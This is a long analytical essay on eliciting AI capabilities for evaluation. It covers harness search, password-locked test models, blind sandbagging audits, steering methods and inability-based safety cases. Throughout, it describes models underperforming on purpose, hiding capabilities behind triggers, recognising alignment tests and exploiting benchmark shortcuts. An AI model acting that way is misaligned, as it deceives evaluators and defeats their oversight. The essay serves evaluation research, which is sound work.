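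The four-problem lead that Khan reports on GPT-4o could easily be luck. The reversal on the full benchmark probably isn't, since it amounts to 31 problems, although each prompt ran only once. The strict prompt also scored 94.0%, the same as sending the question with no instructions. It is unclear which model Khan tested, because the model's identifier carries a date in October 2024, long before OpenAI released GPT-5. Despite these doubts, an evaluator should include a plain prompt in the search even if an elaborate one worked better on the previous model.

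A proposer can fix a failure only if its feedback includes enough detail about what went wrong. Yang and colleagues first converted transcripts into a tidier format, which sometimes removed the detail that explained a failure, and the optimiser did better with the raw files. Scores can also be misleading. Exact matching marked the answer "Marcy Playground was formed first." as wrong because the reference answer was "Marcy Playground". Under exact matching, Qwen3-8B beat the larger Qwen3-32B on HotpotQA, but a more lenient judge reversed the order. An optimiser guided by exact matching can raise its score by getting the model to write shorter answers. Kim and colleagues used the lenient judge for their main results. They also repeated the search with it, and their main findings did not change.

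Feedback is least useful when every run fails. Ministral 3 8B scored 0% on two of the office tasks both before and after optimisation, while the other two small models rose from below 10% to between 59% and 99%. Yang and colleagues plausibly attribute such differences to the models' abilities, but the search method could also explain Ministral's result. Their optimiser kept a revision only if it improved the score, so if Ministral needed three changes before it could complete a single task, the optimiser would have rejected each change when it was tried alone.

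In four of HarnessFlow's six searches, the best harness first appeared in round 10 or later. The average best validation score was 71.5% after three rounds and 74.2% after fifteen, so an evaluator who stopped early would have missed part of the gain. The budget limited each search to fifteen rounds, and a longer search might have found more. Yang and colleagues capped each search at $20 because gains in pilot tests had levelled off by that point. They also found that several separate searches worked better than one long search at the same total cost, since a single search tends to keep producing variations on the same idea.

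Automating the loop does not remove these choices, because people still write the grader's instructions, the scoring rule and the proposer's prompt, as Seong and colleagues point out. They propose a second optimiser that would revise those too, but report no experiments with it.

### What optimisation gained in "Elicitation or Expansion?"

An optimised harness can raise a model's average score by helping it solve the same tasks more reliably or by helping it solve tasks it never solved before. Kim and colleagues call the first effect "elicitation", a narrower meaning than usual, and the second "expansion". They separate the two by comparing pass@1 with pass@k for large *k*.

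The study used five benchmarks. Three are labelling tasks, in which the model reads a text and gives an answer. The answer is a diagnosis for Symptom2Disease, a case's criminal charges for LawBench, and a reaction's starting chemicals for USPTO. In the other two, HotpotQA and AppWorld, the model can act and see the results. In AppWorld, it does this by writing code that operates simulated applications.

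In each benchmark, Kim and colleagues compared an optimised harness with the original one and with a stronger system in the original harness:

- **Labelling tasks:** GPT-OSS-20B, compared with GPT-OSS-120B.
- **HotpotQA:** Qwen3-8B, compared with Qwen3-32B.
- **AppWorld:** GPT-OSS-120B at medium reasoning effort, compared with the same model at high effort.

Claude Opus 5 was the proposer. After each search, the researchers ran each system 64 times on every labelling task and 128 times on every other task. The table gives the percentages for the labelling tasks.

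| Benchmark | Measure | 20B, original harness | 20B, optimised harness | 120B, original harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom2Disease | pass@1 | 82.1 | 84.7 | 85.1 |
| | pass@64 | 95.8 | 94.8 | 95.8 |
| LawBench | pass@1 | 18.9 | 44.0 | 28.0 |
| | pass@64 | 53 | 56 | 60 |
| USPTO | pass@1 | 6.3 | 9.6 | 16.9 |
| | pass@64 | 28 | 32 | 35 |

With the optimised harness, the small model scored 16 points higher on LawBench than a model six times its size on a single attempt (pass@1), but the larger model overtook it at 11 attempts. Most of the small model's gain came from cases it could already solve. It had solved 53 of the 100 cases at least once with the original harness, and it solved 49 of those again with the optimised one, usually much more often. These 49 cases account for 21 of the 25 points gained at pass@1.

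The optimised harness also solved seven cases that the other harness did not, and failed four that the other had solved. Together, the two harnesses solved 60 cases, as many as the larger model did. That comparison favours the small model, because it had twice as many attempts, but it shows that an evaluator who keeps only the winning harness can miss cases that the model solved with the other one.

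The original harness's pass@64 is high partly because it showed the model a new selection of labelled examples on each attempt. It ran at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness in the model's output, but the changing examples meant that its 64 attempts were also a small random search over prompts. The optimised harness rebuilt its store of examples for each attempt. When Kim and colleagues made it reuse one store, its pass@64 on LawBench fell from 56% to 53%, the same as the original harness's, while pass@1 stayed at about 44%.

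The disappearance of a 16-point lead is a solid result. The larger model's final lead of four cases is much weaker evidence that it can solve more cases, since a different set of 100 could easily have changed that lead.

Coverage grew more on the tasks where the model could act. Across all 300 HotpotQA questions, Qwen3-8B with an optimised harness did about as well as Qwen3-32B with the original one. In another search, on GPT-OSS-20B, the optimised system solved 89.0% of the questions at least once in 128 attempts, compared with 85.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. A new query can bring in evidence the model never had, whereas a labelling harness can only rearrange fixed material.

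Results on the hard questions were worse. The original harness solved 70.7% of hard HotpotQA questions at least once in 128 attempts. The optimised harnesses solved 70.7% to 73.2%, and Qwen3-32B solved 78.0%. Optimisation raised coverage of hard AppWorld tasks from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%, but never above the 92.1% that the model reached at high effort.

Kim and colleagues then tested all 40 Qwen3-8B harnesses from one search on the hard HotpotQA questions. All of them scored below Qwen3-32B at every number of attempts from 1 to 128. A new search with more hard questions raised pass@1 on hard questions from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost level with Qwen3-32B's 59.5%, but pass@128 stayed at 73.2%.

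The 40 failures are not independent, because the harnesses share an ancestor, a proposer, a keyword-search program and a test set. The percentages also match 29, 30 and 32 correct answers out of 41, so the gap at 128 attempts is probably only two or three questions. The result is good evidence that this kind of search, run this way, tends to stall on hard questions, but poor evidence that Qwen3-8B cannot answer them.

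The earlier runs with higher limits on model calls and searches don't show whether the limit is in the harnesses or the model, because they used the same search program. A more informative next step would be to change something all the failed harnesses shared, for example by replacing keyword search with a method that matches passages by meaning. If coverage of the hard questions then rises, the limit was in the harnesses, but if several such changes make no difference, a limit in the model becomes more likely.

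An optimised harness's performance may also depend on the tasks used in the search. When Kim and colleagues applied the harness from the labelling search to three new datasets, its pass@64 was 6 to 11 points lower than the original harness's. The harness chose its instructions based on the number of possible labels and their length. On Banking77, where each question has exactly one right label, this rule selected instructions that allowed several labels. In one example, a customer in the United States wanted a new card, and the model's answer was marked wrong because it gave an extra label alongside the correct one.

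### How much of a success belongs to the model

A harness can become so specialised that the model hardly matters. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) used Meta-Harness on ALFWorld, a text-based benchmark of household chores. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, the harness grew from 66 to 503 lines of code and succeeded on every search task. It contained a table of where objects usually are and fixed recipes for heating, cooling and cleaning them, and it never called the model.

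Ding and colleagues divide the gain from an optimised harness into three parts by building two further harnesses. One is the original harness with as much computing as the optimised one uses, for example through repeated attempts and a majority vote. The other is the optimised harness without the shortcuts that reviewers found in it. If $S$ is the score on the search tasks, $H_0$ the original harness and $\hat H$ the optimised one, then

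$$S(\hat H)-S(H_0)=\underbrace{S(\hat H)-S(\hat H_{\text{clean}})}_{\text{shortcuts}}+\underbrace{S(H_{0,\text{scaled}})-S(H_0)}_{\text{extra computing}}+\underbrace{S(\hat H_{\text{clean}})-S(H_{0,\text{scaled}})}_{\text{remainder}}$$

The gain was statistically significant in 21 of 25 combinations of model, benchmark and optimiser. On average, shortcuts accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computing for 14%. Most of the shortcuts came from ALFWorld and LiveMath, a mathematics benchmark where one answer choice was correct unusually often.

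The exact shares depend on what the reviewers, an AI agent with human oversight, count as a shortcut. Using a table that lists the countertop as the usual place for tomatoes is cheating if the claim is about reasoning, but a company with a real kitchen robot might want such a table. Gains that don't come from shortcuts aren't proof of a general improvement. For two models on SWE-bench, none of the gain was attributed to shortcuts, yet the optimised harness did worse than the original on held-out tasks.

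Held-out tasks from the same benchmark may also fail to reveal these shortcuts, because they often follow the same templates as the search tasks. Running a much weaker model in the finished harness is a useful extra check. In the ALFWorld case, the weaker model would have scored the same as any other model.

A person who steers the model can do some of its work too. Problem 6 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles needed to cover all but one square in each row and column of a 2025 × 2025 grid. About six of 600 contestants solved it. *Vibe Reasoning* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, December 2025) stated that every publicly reported AI attempt had failed, and described a solution reached with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and human guidance.

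Without guidance, GPT-5 answered 4,048, from the formula $2n-2$ for an $n\times n$ grid. A researcher told it to check its code and work through small grids. It then found that a 4 × 4 grid needs only five tiles, while the formula gives six. Its next guess, $\lfloor(3n-1)/2\rfloor$, is correct for every grid from 2 × 2 to 8 × 8 but fails at 9 × 9, where it gives 13 tiles instead of 12.

The researcher then pointed out that 2025 is $45^2$ and told GPT-5 to concentrate on square numbers. The model found a block pattern in the best arrangements and proposed that a grid with $n=k^2$ needs $k^2+2k-3$ tiles. For $k=45$ this gives 2,112, the right answer. GPT-5 could not prove that this was the minimum, so the researchers gave the answer to Gemini 3 Pro, which had earlier reached 3,037 when working alone. Gemini produced a proof based on a "fooling set", a collection of grid squares such that no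 tile can cover two of them.

Wu and colleagues argue that the models already had the knowledge and that the human supplied only general guidance, but their appendix weakens this claim. They acknowledge there that in the full transcript the human seems to have told Gemini directly to use a fooling set, to save time after earlier failures. Some other hints were also specific to the problem. The team had made previous attempts, which together fill more than 24,000 lines, and had learned from them which prompts and models worked. Solutions were public by then, and Wu and colleagues compare their proof with one of them, so readers can't rule out that knowing the answer influenced the hints.

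The hints support different claims about what the model can do. Anyone could write "check with code", so GPT-5's correction of its first formula can fairly be credited to GPT-5 with a code tool. A user with some experience of contest problems might try the hint about square numbers without knowing the solution. Wu and colleagues suggest automating this step by running the model once on squares, once on primes, once on powers of two and so on, which would remove the need for a human. Telling the model to use a fooling set gives it a central idea of the proof, so the finished proof is a success of the models and the researchers together.

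Expert steering belongs in the search space if the claim is about what a mathematician could do with these models. If the claim is about what the models can do alone, the evaluator has to turn the successful prompts into a fixed harness and run it on new problems without intervening. To see what the expert adds, the evaluator can have the same person steer a weaker model on comparable problems. Wu and colleagues say that weaker models could not support their method, but they do not report testing this.

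### Choosing between the two kinds of search and combining them

Exhaustive screening and guided exploration cover different things, so the same score can mean different things depending on which search produced it.

| | Exhaustive screening | Guided exploration |
|---|---|---|
| What was covered | Every configuration on a fixed list | The harnesses along the path that the search happened to take |
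| What a success shows | The winning configuration works on similar tasks, if it also does well on held-out tasks | The same, but the evaluator must check how much the harness or a human contributed |
| What a null result shows | No configuration on the list reached the threshold, within sampling error | This search did not find a successful harness; the strength of that evidence depends on how often such a search finds one that exists |
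| Typical bias | Towards settings that people already had in mind | Towards fixes that are close to the starting harness and familiar to the proposer, and towards shortcuts in the search tasks |
| Repeatability | High: others can run the same list again | Low for the search, high for the finished harness |
| Cost | Known in advance, but multiplies with each new factor | Capped by the evaluator, with diagnosis and rewriting as extra costs |

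Repeating a guided search gives some idea of how much its result depends on chance. When Kim and colleagues ran three HotpotQA searches under the same limits, the finished harnesses' pass@1 scores had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. This suggests that the score is fairly repeatable, but all three searches could still have missed the same harnesses. Human exploration is harder to repeat because the person remembers the first attempt.

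An evaluator can use exploration to build a shortlist of harnesses and screening to test it. The evaluator should first read some transcripts by hand and repair anything obviously broken, then run several independent searches, preferably with different starting harnesses and at least two proposers. After stopping all editing, the evaluator should shortlist two harnesses from each search: the one with the best average performance and the one that solved the most tasks that other harnesses missed.

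Four searches of 40 candidates each would produce 160 harnesses. Taking two from each search and adding the four starting harnesses gives a shortlist of 12. Running these with three token budgets and two levels of reasoning effort gives 72 configurations, few enough to screen in full. The screen needs tasks that the optimizers never saw. The final score needs another held-out set, because picking the best of 72 configurations again favors lucky results.

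Evaluators can also begin with a quick screen of standard prompts and tools to find simple harnesses that fail in different ways. These make better starting points for the search than several harnesses that fail on the same tasks. If the whole process finds nothing, evaluators can test the search by planting a capability in the system and checking whether the search finds it.

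## Testing whether the search would find a capability that is there

Suppose an evaluator runs 72 configurations and none gets a model to write a working exploit. This failure is good evidence that the model can't write exploits if the same search would succeed on nine in ten models that can, but very weak evidence if it would succeed on only one in ten.

The probability that a given search finds a capability that is in fact present is the search's detection rate. An evaluator can estimate it by running the search on models whose capability somebody has deliberately hidden:

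1. Take $M$ models that can do the task, and train each to do it badly unless the prompt contains a secret password.
2. Score each model with and without the password, to confirm that the ability is still there and that ordinary prompts don't bring it out.
3. Give the models to the people or program that will run the real search, without the password but with the same tools, budget and stopping rule. Mix in some models that really lack the ability, so that the searchers can't assume there is something to find.
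4. Count the models, $x$, on which the search reaches the score that the claim is about.

If a search succeeds on $x$ of $M$ models, its estimated detection rate is $\hat d=x/M$, which is imprecise unless $M$ is large. If it succeeds on ten models out of ten, its detection rate could still be as low as 74%, because $0.74^{10}$ is about 5%. To support a claim of 95% or more, it would have to succeed on 59 out of 59. These figures assume that the models are independent, which is doubtful if they all share one base model and one training recipe.

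Most studies report the share of the hidden performance that a method recovers:

$$r=\frac{s_{\text{after search}}-s_{\text{locked}}}{s_{\text{with password}}-s_{\text{locked}}}$$

If a model scores 20% when locked, 70% with the password and 60% after the search, the search has recovered $r=80\%$ of the gap between the locked and password scores. That counts as finding the capability if the claim's threshold is 50% but not if it is 65%, so an average recovery of 80% does not mean that the search detects the capability in 80% of cases.

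### The first password-locked models

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) introduced this kind of test model and distinguished exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good responses to a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. Asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the capability.

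The researchers locked a model by training it on two kinds of example. They paired prompts containing the password with a strong model's answers, and prompts without it with a much weaker model's answers. For programming, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to imitate one with 1 billion unless it saw the password. The researchers then tried to recover the locked ability by fine-tuning, using separate problems for locking, elicitation and scoring.

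| Task | Problems | What good demonstrations recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | Almost everything, and often most of it from one demonstration |
| Competition mathematics | 12,500 | Almost everything, and often most of it from one demonstration |
| Explaining a bug in code | 3,726 | A large part from few demonstrations, but never the full password score |
| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Almost everything, but only after a few hundred demonstrations |

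The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. Locked models trained on demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weak model, ended up better than Llama 7B but often scored far below what they scored with the password, however many demonstrations they got. An evaluator who fine-tunes a new model on an older model's outputs, as Anthropic did in its 2024 tests of Claude 3, may therefore miss part of what the new model can do.

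Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to judge answers but no demonstrations. It recovered most of the ability in code writing and bug explanation. It did worse in mathematics because the locked model was imitating a very weak model, and so rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce.

### "The Elicitation Game" and later tests

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of eliciting a hidden capability: prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering. Steering adds a fixed vector to the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing an answer. Some of the test models were only password-locked. Others also had "circuit breaking", further training that disrupts the model's internal representations when the password is missing, so that the lock doesn't depend only on the words the model writes.

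The tasks were multiple-choice questions and code generation. According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both recover the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, while steering failed. Code generation was the hardest case, and Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning because it was the only method that worked there. The results suggest that an evaluator who can only write prompts would have a much lower detection rate on code than on multiple-choice questions, so a single rate can't describe both.

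Le and colleagues then showed that the verdict on steering had been too broad. Instead of adding a vector, they set the activation $h$ to a chosen position $t^{\star}$ along a direction $v$ of length one:

$$h\;\mapsto\;h-(h^{\top}v)\,v+t^{\star}v$$

The direction comes from comparing the model's activations when it answers honestly and when it withholds. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the locked state was at −28 along this direction and the unlocked state at 68. Accuracy stayed low until the edit had moved the activation about 61% of the way, then rose sharply. Setting the position to zero moved it only 29% of the way and recovered 26% of the hidden performance. Setting it to the unlocked value recovered 94% to 101% across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

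On the password-locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, the same method recovered 99% and 94% for two versions of Mistral 7B, and 44% for Gemma 2 9B. It recovered nothing from the circuit-broken models. The earlier failure of steering therefore shows only that the versions Hofstätter and colleagues tried did not work, and a failed search over harnesses is limited in the same way.

These recovery figures are not detection rates for a real evaluator. For the password-locked models, Le and colleagues took the "honest" activations from runs with the password. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) objects that someone who has the password doesn't need an elicitation method. Its own procedure instead uses runs in which the evaluator writes the first words of the model's reply, which brings back part of the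 hidden ability.

### A blind test

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic, comes closest to measuring a detection rate. Sandbagging means a model's concealing what it can do. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless given a password. A blue team had to identify those two and the tasks on which they underperformed, without knowing how any of the models had been trained.

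One of the two, called Cedar, was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that imitated an 8-billion-parameter one on a broad range of tasks. The blue team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, examining activations and trying prompts, including worked examples and sixteen system prompts. Cedar's scores rose less than those of two models with no hidden capabilities, and the blue team declared it the only one of the five fit to deploy.

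In a second phase, the team could train the models. After it fine-tuned Cedar on one transcript of a Claude model solving one task, Cedar's scores rose above their password levels.

The other underperforming model, Oak, did badly only on exercises in breaking into computer systems. Its "password" was the indentation of the text that listed its tools. It failed on purpose when the indentation was the usual four spaces and performed normally when it was two. A search over harnesses would have unlocked Oak if it had happened to vary the indentation, but few evaluators would think to include that factor.

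The blue team had given Oak a 75% chance of underperforming on these exercises after a prompt raised its score by 8 points. The team lowered its estimate to 45% in the second phase, when training on other tasks brought no improvement and there was no time left to train on these exercises. Researchers did that training after the game, and Oak's score rose by about 35 points. The search had missed a capability that one of the team's own methods would have revealed. A detection rate therefore has to describe the whole search, including its deadline and staff, and an evaluator can't infer it from the best technique on the team's list.

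Taylor and colleagues rightly decline to estimate how often the search works, since they had ten test models over two games and a single blue team. The two planted models in the final game are too few to distinguish a search that nearly always works from one that nearly always fails.

### Do planted capabilities resemble natural ones?

A detection rate measured on locked models applies to a real evaluation only if real hidden capabilities are about as hard to find as the locked ones. There are reasons to think the measured rate could be too high or too low.

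Fine-tuning probably recovers planted capabilities more easily than naturally hidden ones. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that their locked models follow a simple rule based on whether the password is present, while a naturally hidden ability may depend on context in complicated ways. They had also trained most of their models to do the task well when given the password, which made the good behaviour easier to bring out. To check how much the locking method mattered, they trained small models from scratch on a toy task of applying simple functions in sequence. Models locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards by fine-tuning, but all of them eventually unlocked.

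Le and colleagues' measurements also suggest that the lock is simple, with the two states at separate positions along one direction. That direction depended on how the researchers had made the model underperform. A direction found by studying a model fine-tuned to underperform on school science questions also recovered hidden knowledge about hazardous subjects, but it did not work on a model that underperformed because of its instructions. Success against one kind of lock is therefore only weak evidence about another kind.

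Tests on locked models could overstate or understate how well prompting finds a capability. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to protect their models against clever prompts, and they consider those models a poor test of prompting methods. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) requires a test model to keep withholding the capability under the methods being tested, since breaking a weak lock shows only that the lock was weak. The model must also demonstrably retain the capability, because otherwise elicitation may fail only because training destroyed it. Cedar meets both conditions for prompting, but the red team built it to defeat exactly the prompts that an evaluator would try. When an ability is hard to elicit by prompting but nobody has deliberately hidden it, asking the model to reason step by step is sometimes enough to bring it out.

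The mismatch is bigger for harnesses. In the *Blow Out* case, Qwen3-8B failed because a search query never retrieved the text it needed, not because the model was locked. A detection rate from password-locked models would not show whether an elicitation search can repair a query. Greenblatt and colleagues exclude gains from tools for the same reason.

An evaluator can test a search over harnesses using tasks that a model is known to solve in one harness but not in the standard one. The evaluator withholds the successful harness and has a new team or optimiser start from the standard one. The share of these tasks that the new search gets the model to solve estimates how often such a search would find a capability that the standard harness misses. This estimate will probably be too high, because the tasks come from successes that people have already found, and people find the easy ones first.

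### Fine-tuning can reveal a skill or teach it

Prompting can miss a capability because no prompt elicits it or because nobody thinks of one that does. Fine-tuning avoids this problem by changing the model's weights. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) found that when training seemed to have removed a capability, a little more training often brought it back, which suggests the capability had been suppressed rather than erased.

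But training can also teach the model something new. After the blind test, Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on one won or drawn game of noughts and crosses against a program that always plays the same way. Most models then scored close to 100%, because they could repeat the demonstrated moves. The password raised Oak's score by 13 points, and training raised it by about 35. The other 22 points came either from new learning or from correcting ordinary under-elicitation that the password didn't fix. The researchers also kept whichever stage of training scored best on the evaluation itself, so every gain includes some luck.

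Four checks help to separate the two explanations:

- **Train a comparison model on the same examples.** If a model that lacks the capability gains as much, the examples probably taught it. The blue team's reference model, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama, gained 10 points on one group of reasoning tasks, so a similar gain in a suspect model would have meant little.
- **Vary the number of examples.** A jump after one demonstration of a varied task suggests that the skill was already there. A slow rise is ambiguous, since the locked models in the 2024 study needed hundreds of examples to recover on multiple-choice questions.
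- **Score different tasks from the ones in training.** After training on a single science question, Cedar improved by 17 points on the computer-security exercises, which that question could hardly have taught. A lack of transfer proves less, because Oak showed almost none.
- **Use demonstrations that are worse than the result.** A model trained on Llama 7B's answers that ends up beating Llama 7B can't have copied the difference.

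*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions that distinguish teaching from eliciting. In practice the difference is a matter of degree, and how much it matters depends on the claim. If anyone can download the weights, almost every user can unlock a skill that takes training on only one demonstration, whether or not the model "had" it before. If users can only send prompts to a company's server, the same result shows that a little training unlocks the skill, but the evaluator still has to check whether any prompt could elicit it.

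### Sorting failures by reading transcripts

Most evaluators can't build dozens of locked models for each search, but they can read the failed runs and judge which failures a better set-up would remove. METR (2024) published guidelines for this that divide failures into three groups.

| Kind of failure | What marks it in a transcript | Examples | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious: easy to fix, and the fix would work on nearly all tasks | An attentive reader without expertise can spot and correct it; it recurs, mostly in the same direction | Refusing; waiting for a human to confirm; stopping with most of the budget left; instructions cut off by a bug | Fix it, even if it first appears in the final test |
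| Real: no obvious fix | Errors go in different directions, or need knowledge specific to the task | Faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea; losing track of the goal; missing information given earlier | Try to fix it during development, then let remaining failures count |
| Tradeoff: easy to fix here, but the fix would do harm elsewhere | A clear pattern whose simple correction produces the opposite fault | Checking every step until the budget runs out; giving up on an approach too early; summaries that leave out too much | Either treat as spurious, or fix it during development and let the rest count |

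The direction of errors is the most useful of these signs. One sentence in the prompt may correct a model that always underestimates the difficulty of tasks, but no single sentence will correct one that overestimates some and underestimates others. By this standard, the *Blow Out* failure looks spurious, since it was the same in every run and a reader who knew nothing about film could have spotted it.

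METR's procedure starts with a development set of tasks. The evaluator reads the failures, fixes the most important causes and runs the tasks again. This continues until no spurious failures remain and the evaluator has either dealt with every major type of failure or fixed the top five and seen new ones appear. The evaluator then runs the final test on separate tasks. If a spurious failure turns up in that test, the evaluator may repair it and repeat the run, correct it by hand and let the run continue, or count the run as a success.

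Counting a refusal as a success is risky because a model that refused a task has not shown that it could have done it. METR acknowledges that treating real failures as spurious leads to overestimates of capability, and that treating spurious failures as real leads to underestimates. Overestimating is the safer error when the claim is that a model can't do something, but a claim that it can requires a repeated run.

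METR also lists warning signs in the scores. Success should fall as tasks get harder, so a model that fails many easy tasks was probably poorly elicited. If excluding or repeating "spurious" runs lowers the total score, somebody may be manipulating the result. Every failed run comes with a written explanation, so outsiders can check whether it was classified correctly. METR further suggests trying the whole procedure on a password-locked model. That would measure how often the procedure, which relies on judgement, detects a hidden capability.

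METR called the guidelines informed guesses when it published them. It had not run a full evaluation with them or tested whether the three groups behave as described. The guidelines also predate today's agents, so some of the spurious failures they list, such as a model claiming that it can't use the internet, are probably rarer now. Transcripts also have a more basic limit, because they show what went wrong in the approach the model took but not approaches that the harness never allowed.

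### When a better set-up does not bring a better score

All these methods rely on the assumption that removing an obstacle lets the model do better. The assumption fails when a model underperforms deliberately, because its score then depends on what it infers about the purpose of the test, and more tools or a larger budget may change nothing. Training may not fix this either. Taylor and colleagues note that such a model could perform well whenever it detects training and underperform elsewhere, or avoid good answers so consistently that reinforcement learning has nothing to reward. Their own locked models did neither, because the red team had trained them directly to underperform and they were not doing so strategically.

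Apollo Research tests for deliberate underperformance by giving a model a reason to score low. In the test of GPT-5.5, the model learned from its context that a high score might lead developers to remove the ability or block its release. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports only the general conclusion from April 2026, which was that there was no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm through scheming than the models it was compared with. According to OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.5 answered every question correctly in two of the tests, with or without the incentive. It scored 99.6% in a third, where it had a reason to stay below 50%. It was the first OpenAI model in Apollo's tests that did not underperform on any task of this type.

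The model's written reasoning makes this result harder to interpret. In 52% of the third test's runs with an incentive, GPT-5.5 showed at least moderate signs of recognising a test of its alignment, compared with 0% of the matching runs without an incentive. In some of the runs with an incentive, it identified the test as a sandbagging test. Across all of Apollo's tests, the rate was 22.1%, compared with 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex. GPT-5.5 may have answered honestly because it had no tendency to do otherwise, or because it recognised what the evaluators were looking for.

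Results differed for other models. Apollo found that an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did underperform strategically, and in May 2026 it reported that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of test awareness it had observed so far.

Apollo could interpret a score of 99.6% because it left almost no room for hidden capability on those questions. A low score on a dangerous task that no one has seen the model complete has no such reference point. Evaluators can still vary the stated consequences of a high score and see whether performance changes. A drop when the model is given a reason to score low would be strong evidence of deliberate underperformance, but equal scores would not rule it out, because the model could be holding back in both conditions.

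## What a failed search supports

Even when a carefully planned search with a measured detection rate produces only failures, an evaluator needs a further argument to conclude that the model cannot do X. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicts that early safety cases will rely on such inability arguments, and that later ones will need other arguments once models cross dangerous thresholds.

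*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) presents an inability argument for cyber-attacks. It starts with the attacks that need the least skill, because a model too weak to help with those is unlikely to be dangerous with others. One claim is that the model cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding or exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. Capture-the-flag exercises stand in for real attacks, and the scores of people at each skill level set the thresholds for the model. The template also lists "defeaters", which are reasons a step in the argument might fail.

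In general terms, the argument has five premises:

1. The tasks represent X.
2. The search space covers what the relevant users could try.
3. The search would have found a success if there had been one to find.
4. The model did not hold back.
5. Later methods will not change the result soon.

If the five premises are independent and each has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is only about 59%. Goemans and colleagues treat their own claims as either true or false, and suggest assigning probabilities to them in future work.

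### Objections to the premises

A capture-the-flag exercise is simpler than a real attack and may allow fewer ways to succeed. Barnett and Thiergart warn that test tasks can be too narrow, and that a model working without the test's constraints might find approaches nobody tested. Goemans and colleagues would address this by choosing tasks that resemble necessary steps of the attack, and by testing people on them to see what each score means in practice. This works well if the attack cannot succeed without the tested step, but less well if the only evidence is that people who are good at the tested task tend to be good at the attack, since models often have a different mix of strengths than people. Developers also have a commercial reason to pick tasks that their model fails, so someone outside the company should check the choice.

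The second premise is hard to establish because a few evaluators with a deadline have to stand in for everyone who might misuse the model. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, proposes comparing the two groups' labour and skill. A team of 100 full-time contractors is larger than the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists, and its members are probably more skilled. If somebody publishes a better harness, the team can use it too. But the team can't match the whole open-source community, and Barnett and Thiergart doubt that evaluators can match a state. Evaluators can gain an advantage by testing a version of the model without safety training, or by fine-tuning it, but they lose that advantage if somebody steals or publishes the weights.

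Even a skilled team needs more than one harness. In *From Evidence to Action* (2026), a study of how tool-using agents fail, a Qwen model attempted the same 570 cases in two harnesses, Qwen Code and Inspect, three times in each. If a case counts as solved when at least two of the three runs succeed, the model solved 75 cases only in Qwen Code and 59 only in Inspect. An evaluator who had used only Inspect would have recorded those 75 cases as failures. With only three runs per case, some of these disagreements are probably due to chance.

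The objection to the third premise is that evaluators don't know what their search missed. Goemans and colleagues rely on revising repeatedly, along the lines of METR's guidelines, until further work brings diminishing returns. But a search can stop improving because the revisions keep repeating the same kind of fix. A better reply is to measure how often the search detects test capabilities, provided they resemble the capability being evaluated.

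On the fourth premise, Goemans and colleagues considered the models of November 2024 very unlikely to be capable of underperforming strategically. That judgment is out of date, since Apollo Research later found an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 doing so. An evaluator now needs a positive argument that the model did not hold back.

The last premise is open to objection because weights can remain available for years after the evaluation, while harnesses keep improving. The standard inability argument in *Safety Cases* (2024) includes a similar condition, that the system must stay incapable of the test tasks even as it learns or people modify it during deployment. Developers can meet the objection by leaving a margin below the dangerous score and repeating the tests, as long as they can still withdraw the model.

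### Redwood Research's two arguments

Redwood Research distinguishes two uses of elicitation. The first is to bound what people could get out of a model, which is the comparison of labour and skill above. The second is to bound what the model might do in deployment if something there brings out behaviour that the evaluation did not. Redwood's post gives two arguments for when elicitation can do the second, and both address the fourth premise.

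The first argument relies on prompting a "helpful-only" model, a version that the developer has trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful requests. It has three steps:

1. The developer lists the ways in which the model might underperform. It might sandbag, have an aversion to causing harm, or imitate what a human would write instead of working out how best to do the task.
2. Helpful-only training removes most of these habits, because they show up in training as well as in the test. A model that is averse to harm will balk at any dangerous tasks in the training data, and the training will correct it.
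3. The habits that survive are unlikely. The main worry is a model that sandbags on only a few important tasks, which may never come up in helpful-only training.

Three kinds of evidence could support the third step: evidence that the model can't think of sandbagging as a strategy, scores that fit the trend set by smaller models, and better performance on easy tasks than on hard ones, as an honest model would normally show. Redwood Research points out that if a sandbagging model underperforms on only a few tasks, the low scores stand out, but if it underperforms on many, developers trying to improve the model are more likely to train the sandbagging away.

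The first kind of evidence is much harder to obtain now than when Redwood Research wrote the post. In Apollo's tests, GPT-5.5 sometimes identified that it was in a sandbagging test. The other two kinds help only if evaluators know roughly what score to expect. A model's low score on an unfamiliar skill, such as manipulating its own activations to fool a detector, would not look suspicious.

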